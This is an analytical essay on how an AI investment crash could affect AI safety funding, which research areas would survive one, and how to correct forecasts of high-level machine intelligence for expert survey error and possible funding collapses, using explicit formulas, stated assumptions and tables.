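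Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based that figure on the last private share price in October. At the price investors paid in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The $32 billion gain, in under a month, came entirely from the higher share price, and a fall in the price could shrink the pledge just as quickly.

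The pledge is also not legally binding. Anthropic's prospectus calls it a "voluntary, revocable" statement of intent. The founders must wait up to a year before selling all their shares, and most employees must wait up to 180 days. If the price collapsed before spring 2027, most employees would not yet have been able to sell or give away most of their shares. Some of the money will then sit in donor-advised funds, whose donors have given up the money but can take as long as they like to choose a charity.

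Nobody has said how much of this will go to safety. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for its grants, and many of the employees and founders care about global poverty or animals.

The older donors are exposed too. Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Bass (2026), a hostile critic posting on X, claims that this stake has grown from $500 million to $7.7 billion and makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Nobody has confirmed these figures. He argues that the safety groups Good Ventures funds cannot judge Anthropic fairly. Coefficient Giving has since announced that by default it will give a malaria charity any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies, so that it has no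 financial interest in the policies it supports.

### A stress test

The effect of a crash on each funder depends on how closely its giving follows the value of AI companies. Let dependence be 1 if giving falls in exact proportion to that value, and 0 if it does not change at all. Then

money left = present giving × (1 − dependence × fall in value).

A funder with a dependence of 0.7 would give 35 per cent less after a 50 per cent fall, and 56 per cent less after an 80 per cent fall. The amounts below are the expected totals for 2026. All dependence figures are assumptions.

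| Source | Amount in 2026 | Assumed dependence | Left after a 50% fall | Left after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 0.7 | $650 million | $440 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 1.0 | $125 million | $50 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 0.5 | $150 million | $120 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund; Lightcone Commons | $109 million | 0.8 | $65 million | $39 million |
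| Macroscopic | $100 million | 0.6 | $70 million | $52 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 0.3 | $85 million | $76 million |
| Smaller funders | $93 million | 0.5 | $70 million | $56 million |
| All philanthropy | $1,852 million | | $1,215 million | $833 million |
| Company teams | Unknown | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |
| Governments and universities | Unknown | 0.2 | 90% | 84% |

Coefficient Giving's figure is high because Meta, Moskovitz's other main source of wealth, has also invested heavily in AI. Astralis's figure is low because it accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, though some of its donors may own AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation depends almost entirely on one company.

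On these assumptions, philanthropy would keep about two thirds of its money after a 50 per cent fall and 45 per cent, or $833 million, after an 80 per cent fall. Even the lower amount is well above the $566 million that the same funders gave in 2025, because the planned increase for 2026 is so large. If every funder had a dependence of 1, the total would be $926 million after a 50 per cent fall and $370 million after an 80 per cent fall. Of these four outcomes, only the $370 million total is below the 2025 level.

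However, the 2026 amounts may be inflated, and donors do not cut every cause equally. Coefficient Giving has promised an additional $1.75 billion a year, on average, for 2027 and 2028 to charities recommended by GiveWell, an adviser on effective giving. Most of these charities work in global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it expects other donors to give more in the coming years.

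Suppose that Coefficient Giving planned to spend $1.75 billion a year on global health and $1 billion on safety, or $2.75 billion in all. A 35 per cent cut would leave $1.79 billion. If it kept its global health promises in full, safety would get about $40 million, less than in 2023. This is a pessimistic case, because the donors could spend their savings or delay some health grants. But it shows that which grants a donor cuts first can matter more than how much money it loses.

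Multi-year funding would delay some of the damage from a crash. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Groups with this kind of funding would have time to find other work or funders, as explanation researchers at the University of Southern California did after 1987, but small groups that rely on a series of short grants would not.

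Having several funders would give a safety group only limited protection in a crash. The research group FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million of commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having all three would protect FAR.AI if one failed as FTX did, but a fall in technology shares would hurt them all at once.

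Company teams are the hardest to estimate. Anthropic was funding itself in the first half of 2026, so a dependence of 1 is pessimistic if only share prices fall. The same figure could be too optimistic if customers also leave, because research on problems that might arise in five years is easier to cut than the work that keeps a product running.

The new pledges could make up for some of these losses. At $87.64 a share, Anthropic's charitable commitments and its founders' pledge are worth about $262 billion. Assuming donors gave away 5 per cent of this each year and spent a tenth of that on safety, safety research would receive $1.3 billion a year. This would drop to $655 million if the share price fell by 50 per cent, and to $262 million if it fell by 80 per cent. Even the lowest figure is more than five times what Open Philanthropy spent on safety in 2023, though it depends on the founders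 keeping their pledge.

### Would a crash help or harm safety?

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks people who fund or study AI safety about the possibility that the leading laboratories' value or revenue will fall by 80 per cent within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of a 10 per cent chance, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the funders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both depend heavily on AI.

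A commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money for safety would be "worth much less in that world". If AI stalled, researchers would have more years to solve the same problems. The philanthropic total for 2026 is also only about 0.2 per cent of the $828 billion that five technology companies plan to spend on data centres and other assets. A crash could take hundreds of billions of dollars away from developing more powerful AI, while donors could keep most safety researchers employed for a fraction of one per cent of that.

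The argument depends on which kind of research slows down more. Suppose that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in T years without a crash. After a crash, AI progress continues at a fraction c of its old pace and safety research at a fraction s. Then

safety research done in time = s × T / c,

measured in years of work at the old pace. If T is 10, c is 0.5 and s is 0.66, the wait doubles to 20 years and researchers complete 13.2 years' worth of safety work instead of 10. The crash has helped. If AI progress slows only to 0.8 of its old pace, the wait is 12.5 years and they complete only 8.25 years' worth, so the crash has done harm.

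Progress does not fall in proportion to spending. Laboratories already own many chips, and they could keep improving their algorithms even if they cancelled data centres. Safety groups spend most of their money on people, so they would soon lose staff if their funding were cut. These differences make the second result more plausible than the comparison of budgets suggests, but a collapse could also slow hardware progress.

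Ten extra years of safety research on weak models might be worth less than two extra years on strong ones, because some safety work is only possible once models can do certain things. For example, nobody could study how models hide their reasoning until models reasoned well enough to hide it.

A crash could make AI companies more or less careful about safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios that Anthropic was by far the most responsible company but argued that racing makes every company cut corners. If he is right, a crash that ended the race might make companies more careful. But a company close to bankruptcy might release a model early for the income, and the survivors might be those that had spent least on safety.

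A crash might also affect only some countries. Chen's commenters wondered whether Chinese laboratories would stall at the same time, and Chen raised the possibility that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Either a partial crash or such a shutdown could cut safety research without much slowing the most advanced AI work.

The historical evidence slightly favours the pessimists. When expert systems lost favour, research on explaining them became scarce for about twenty years, and the AI systems that eventually succeeded were of a different kind. Few researchers had the money to make use of the delay.

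### Which research could continue

In the earlier collapses, whether research survived was more closely linked to its independence from a single technique than to outside funding or regulation. Present research can be ranked roughly by that independence and by whether it needs access to the newest models, though each entry in the ranking is a judgement.

| Research | Needs the newest models | Tied to present AI designs | Prospects after a crash |
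|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Partly | Shrinks if companies release fewer models |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Usually | Yes | Uncertain even without a crash |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | No, though they help | Yes, to neural networks | Could continue on a small budget |
| Formal verification | No | No | Has other customers |
| Theory of controllable AI | No | Mostly no | Cheap, but has few funders |

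Companies decide who may examine their newest models, and a company in financial trouble has less time to help outsiders. Researchers could keep working through a crash on models whose weights are already public, because nobody can withdraw those copies. But if some laboratory kept improving its own models, the public ones would gradually become less representative of the systems in use.

Like XPLAIN, the 1980s program that explained medical advice, monitoring written reasoning works only while AI systems have a particular structure. If companies build models that do most of their reasoning internally, there will be little written reasoning to monitor, however much money the monitors' developers have.

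Reverse engineering is less fragile and not very expensive. Assuming each of its 100 to 200 researchers costs $400,000 a year, including computing, the whole field costs $40 million to $80 million a year, or 5 to 10 per cent of what philanthropy would have left after an 80 per cent fall. A few donors could keep it going, but they would have to favour it over work with quicker results, which Anthropic and DeepMind no longer do.

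Theoretical work costs even less and needs no data centre, but it still depends on willing funders. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each.

Losing a small, independent donor could therefore do more damage than its budget suggests. Coefficient Giving estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it can usually offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas. Those areas would have few other sources of funding if their donors lost their money in a crash.

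## How to adjust a timeline for survey error and a possible funding collapse

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. A forecaster who starts from that date needs to correct it for the experts' likely errors and for a possible funding collapse. The first correction, the survey discount, can move the date earlier or later, while the second almost always moves it later. The two rest on different evidence, so it is safest to estimate them separately.

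### Why adding a fixed delay does not work

A crude way to adjust a timeline is to add the delay from an early AI forecast. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion within 10 years and it took 40, so a forecaster might add 30 years to every date and expect HLMI in 2077 instead of 2047.

The 30-year delay comes from one forecast by two unusually bold men. It also ignores how far ahead a forecast looks, since adding 30 years to an event that experts expect next year would be absurd. And it assumes that experts still predict events too early. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by 2050. Adding 30 years would have moved that to 2080, but AI solved one in 2026.

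### Multiplying the wait

A better method is to multiply the forecast wait by a factor:

corrected date = year of the survey + factor × forecast wait.

A factor above one means the experts were too optimistic, and one below means they were too cautious. The table gives the factor for each of five past forecasts, and the date for HLMI if the 2023 survey's 24-year wait were off by the same factor.

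| Past forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Factor | Date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in mathematics (2023) | 27 years | 3 years | 0.11 | 2026 |
| Simple Python programs (2016) | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 | 2035 |
| High-school history essay (2016) | 7 years | 7 years | 1 | 2047 |
| Adult-human-level intelligence (1972) | 42 years | 50 years or more | 1.2 or more | 2052 or later |
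| World chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 | 2119 |

HLMI had not arrived by December 2026, so the factor from mathematics is too low for it. Recent errors on computer work mostly imply factors below one, but HLMI also requires physical work, for which experts have more often predicted dates that were too early. A factor of about 0.8 gives some weight to both, but it is only a best guess.

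A single survey can err in both directions. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology in 2025, but they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did, according to Epoch AI.

### How the range widens

Uncertainty about the factor affects a timeline more than the best guess of its value does. Suppose an expert at the end of 2026 gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 10 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 40. The expert's 80 per cent range runs from half the median to twice the median.

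Suppose also that a forecaster's best guess for the factor is 0.8, and that the forecaster is 80 per cent sure it lies between a third of that and three times that (0.27 to 2.4). Three times is 1.58 doublings. If the two uncertainties are independent, and both follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, they combine as

total spread = √(1² + 1.58²) ≈ 1.87 doublings, or a factor of about 3.7 each way.

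| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's timeline | 2036 | 2046 | 2066 |
| After the correction | 2031 | 2042 | 2085 |

The median moves by four years, while the gap between the 10 and 90 per cent dates grows from 30 years to 54. Allowing for a factor of three in either direction is reasonable, because in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking about full automation of labour instead of high-level machine intelligence raised the median wait from 24 years to 93, a factor of 3.9.

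A good short-term forecasting record is only a weak reason to choose a narrower range. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that people who forecast the next year or two learn that things change more slowly than most people think. That lesson could mislead them when they forecast decades ahead. The essay quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. A later study found fairly accurate 25-year forecasts, but they concerned slow-moving features of world politics, and AI has been changing faster than those.

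### The chance of a collapse

For the funding correction, a forecaster needs the chance that a collapse begins in a given year. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that analysts used as a benchmark for Metaculus forecasts, gives one estimate. If n collapses have happened in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, then

hazard rate = (n + 1) / (70 + 2),

and

chance within five years = 1 − (1 − hazard rate)⁵.

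| What the forecaster counts | n | Hazard rate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the collapse of the late 1980s | 1 | 2.8% | 13% |
| The cuts of the 1970s as well | 2 | 4.2% | 19% |
| Machine translation and neural networks as well | 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| British and American cuts separately, and DARPA's speech programme | 6 | 9.7% | 40% |

Every row uses the same history and changes only the definition of a collapse. A forecaster who quotes 40 per cent counts the loss of a single speech programme as equal to the crash of the late 1980s. That figure may suit someone who works in one branch of AI, but it is far too high for the whole field. For a general collapse, the strict definition gives 13 per cent, and allowing for the disputed 1970s raises this to 19 per cent.

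The rule adds one imaginary collapse and one imaginary quiet year to the record, because a single event is weak evidence of how rare such events are. One collapse in 70 years therefore gives 2/72, or about 2.8 per cent a year, which is about twice the simple rate of 1/70, or 1.4 per cent. Dividing the record into five-year periods hardly changes the result. One collapse in 14 periods gives 2/16, or 12.5 per cent per period, compared with about 13 per cent when the yearly rate is compounded over five years.

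The lack of a collapse since 2012 is also weak evidence that funding is safe. At a hazard rate of 2.8 per cent a year, there is a 67 per cent chance of getting through 14 years without one. *Hurdles of using forecasting* explains why such records can be misleading. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always predicts about zero will usually look better than one who predicts 2 per cent until the catastrophe happens, which takes about 50 years on average.

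### Whether the old cases still apply

A good argument for abandoning this reference class altogether is that decades of mostly public funding may be weak evidence of how long today's private funding will last.

A forecaster could respond by counting only the years since AlexNet started the present boom in 2012. That gives no collapses in 14 years, so the hazard rate is

(0 + 1) / (14 + 2) = 6.25 per cent,

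which implies a 28 per cent chance within five years. Throwing out every known collapse has made a collapse look more likely. The reason is that Laplace's rule starts from even odds and needs a long record to move away from them, so it is a poor tool for a 14-year history.

Large private investment booms are a more useful comparison. The telecoms crash suggests that AI investment could quite possibly fall sharply even while use of the technology keeps growing. On this view, a collapse might be at least as likely as the record of past AI funding collapses implies, but do less damage to research.

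In 2023 Grunewald judged the chance that AI investment would fall by half by 2030 to be 5 per cent, lower than the 19 per cent from the historical record. A forecaster who weights the two equally would use 12 per cent. If several of the warning signs listed earlier appeared together, they should count for more than any of these starting figures.

### How long a slump would delay AI

Suppose that a slump lasts L years and that AI progresses at a fraction r of its normal pace during it. The field then completes r × L years' worth of normal progress, so the slump costs

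delay = (1 − r) × L.

A slump of five years at half speed causes a delay of 2.5 years. If the chance of such a slump is 19 per cent, it adds 0.19 × 2.5, or about half a year, to the average date. The table gives the delay in years for other slumps, with the average delay at a 19 per cent chance in brackets.

| Length of slump | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 (0.3) | 1 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.1) |
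| 5 years | 3.8 (0.7) | 2.5 (0.5) | 1.3 (0.2) |
| 10 years | 7.5 (1.4) | 5 (1.0) | 2.5 (0.5) |
| 20 years | 15 (2.9) | 10 (1.9) | 5 (1.0) |

The 20-year row corresponds to Haigh's "two-decade slump" after the expert-systems boom. Even a slump that long adds less than three years on average, because in most futures it does not happen. But the average does not describe any of those futures well. A laboratory planning its budget should prepare for either no delay or several years of delay, because a six-month delay is unlikely.

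The formula overstates the delay when HLMI is close. If only one year of normal progress remains, that year takes two at half speed, so the delay is one year even if the slump lasts longer. The formula understates the delay for distant timelines, because a collapse could come after the first five years. At a hazard rate of 4.2 per cent, the chance of at least one collapse in 20 years is 57 per cent, and a single slump of five years at half speed would add about 1.4 years to the average.

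### How much progress comes from algorithms

The most uncertain number in the formula is r. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find algorithms that use it better. If a slump stopped the growth in computing power but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, r would equal the share of progress that comes from better algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to estimate that share. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and then assumed that

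capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much capability extra computing power adds and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because each generation used one training recipe. They could then calculate how fast b had risen among the best models.

Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. So

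r ≈ 0.3 / 0.55 ≈ 0.54.

The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so r is between about 0.2 and 0.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was much lower for the newest LLaMA generation than for the older two.

Ho and colleagues also report that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year by looking at the cheapest models to reach each level of capability. A forecaster cannot use such figures directly as r. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that algorithms may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than they produce new ones.

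*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that models have become cheaper to run mostly through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If a slump led to fewer new frontier models, small models would have less to imitate, so running costs might also fall more slowly.

Anthropic's recent figures suggest that algorithms play a larger role. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. It also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that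 set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

The size of a training run leaves out the computing power that companies use to try out ideas, most of which never reach a finished model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many recent gains came from algorithms but computing power remains an important basis for research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He also expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

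### Why algorithms need computing power

If algorithms improve only because researchers run ever more experiments, then r is much lower than 0.54. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They also assume that good ideas become harder to find, so steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in the computing power used for experiments. In their main model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete.

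They also tested a version in which research staff keep growing by 60 per cent a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts progress by about 45 per cent, so r is 0.55. Progress in this version is linear in the growth of computing power, so stopping that growth would cut progress by about 90 per cent and leave r at 0.1.

In this model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. For AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Slower growth alone causes these delays, without a funding collapse.

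More recent evidence counts against such a strict link. A team from METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

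Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less than half the credit. Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour stays the same and research compute halves, software progress continues at 0.5^0.45, or 73 per cent, of its old pace. But AI now does part of the labour and runs on the same kind of chips, so a slump could reduce labour too. If both inputs halved, progress would fall to 50 per cent of its old pace.

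Some algorithms help only at large scale, which is another reason to lower r. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that frontier developers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less. Researchers may also miss a good idea if they can only afford to test it on a small model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless computing power grows.

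The same paper suggests in reply that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. In a slump, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work without that growth.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is modest if companies measure their progress every few months, since computing power grows little between measurements. In an invented example, a year's new algorithms give a gain of about 3.3 times when used to train a larger model, and 2.5 times at the previous year's training scale. In logarithmic terms, the smaller gain is about three quarters of the larger one.

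| Assumed slump | r |
|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing, algorithms keep their pace | 0.54 (0.2 to 0.9) |
| Training compute stops growing and research compute halves | 0.4 |
| Training compute stops growing, and research compute and labour both halve | 0.27 |
| Compute growth halves, staff keep growing | 0.55 |
| Compute growth stops, staff keep growing | 0.1 |

The second and third rows multiply Ho and colleagues' estimate by the results of Tadepalli's formula. Half of normal speed is therefore a fair assumption for a mild slump. For a collapse that also cuts research budgets, 0.3 or 0.4 times normal speed is more realistic, and 0.1 is possible.

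*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) provides a rough check on the table. It estimates that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In the paper's example of a typical company, that share is now 64 per cent, so research would keep just under a quarter of its computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, research would then run at about half speed, and a one-year delay would take about two years to build up. This result is within the table's range, though Larsen and Dean are not confident in the details of their proposal.

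### Why chips might stop getting better

Chips kept improving through earlier AI winters because other customers paid for them. AI companies now help pay for each new generation, so a funding collapse could slow that improvement too.

The size of the effect depends on how much growth in computing power comes from better chips and how much from buying more of them. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. Growth of 4.5 times a year is about 2.2 doublings. Grunewald cited estimates that chips' computing power per dollar doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years, or 0.3 to 0.7 doublings a year. So better chips provided about 15 to 31 per cent of the growth, and higher spending provided the rest.

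A funding collapse today could slow both spending growth and chip improvement, the two sources of growth in computing power. If spending levelled off but chips kept improving as fast, computing power would grow at 15 to 31 per cent of its former rate. If the loss of AI customers also halved the rate of chip improvement, that would drop to between 8 and 15 per cent.

Some of this damage would take years to appear, because existing chips would keep working and chip makers work on new designs years ahead. r might stay fairly high in a two-year slump but would probably fall in a ten-year one as the equipment aged, so a forecaster who assumes a long slump should usually assume a lower r.

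### A worked example

Take the expert whose median for HLMI was 2046. After the survey correction, the median was 2042, with a range from 2031 to 2085.

To adjust for a possible collapse, suppose the hazard rate is 4.2 per cent and a slump would last five years with r at 0.4, so the delay would be 3 years. The chance of a collapse in the next five years is 19 per cent, which adds about 0.6 years to the average. Over the full 16 years to 2042, the chance is 49 per cent, which adds about 1.5 years, moving the central date to 2043 or 2044.

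A much more pessimistic forecaster might accept the 40 per cent chance and assume a 20-year slump with r at 0.1. The delay would be 18 years, which would add about 7 years to the average. That combination is hard to defend, because the 40 per cent figure counts the loss of small programmes, while the 20-year figure comes from the worst collapse on record. Counting small losses raises the chance of a collapse but also makes the typical collapse milder.

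### Double counting

The two corrections can overlap. The 1972 poll gives a factor of at least 1.2, but the 50 years after it include the collapse of the late 1980s. A forecaster who uses that factor and then adds a delay for a future collapse may count the effect of funding cuts twice. It is safer to base the factor on errors since 2012, because no general collapse has interrupted that period.

The size of the adjustment also depends on the starting forecast. The AI Impacts dates for HLMI assume undisrupted science, so they presumably exclude a funding collapse. Forecasts on Metaculus and from the LEAP panel don't make that assumption, and some forecasters will already have allowed for a slump. Adding the full delay to their dates would count part of the slump twice, but nobody knows how much to subtract from the delay.

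The choice of a normal pace can also cause double counting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Suppose experts in 2023 assumed that year's pace would continue, and progress has since doubled in speed. A slump that halved the present speed would only return AI to the pace they assumed, so their original date would need no delay for the slump. A forecaster who has already shortened the timeline because of the acceleration should include the delay, because the slump would take away the extra speed.

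Faster progress could also make the correction unimportant. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress required AI to make its researchers about ten times as productive. If that help keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and a collapse would have only about a 4 per cent chance of starting before then. This extrapolation conflicts with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which excludes any case in which AI keeps improving itself without more computing power.

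Finally, the chance of a collapse depends on AI's progress. Investors are more likely to leave if AI disappoints them, and disappointing AI is probably also further from HLMI. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that HLMI takes 10 years with fast progress and 30 with slow progress. If the chance of a collapse is 5 per cent with fast progress and 33 per cent with slow progress, the overall chance is still 19 per cent. A collapse that delays HLMI by three years then adds, on average, less than two months to the fast timeline and about a year to the slow one. A forecaster who cares most about HLMI arriving early should therefore expect very little extra time from a possible funding collapse.
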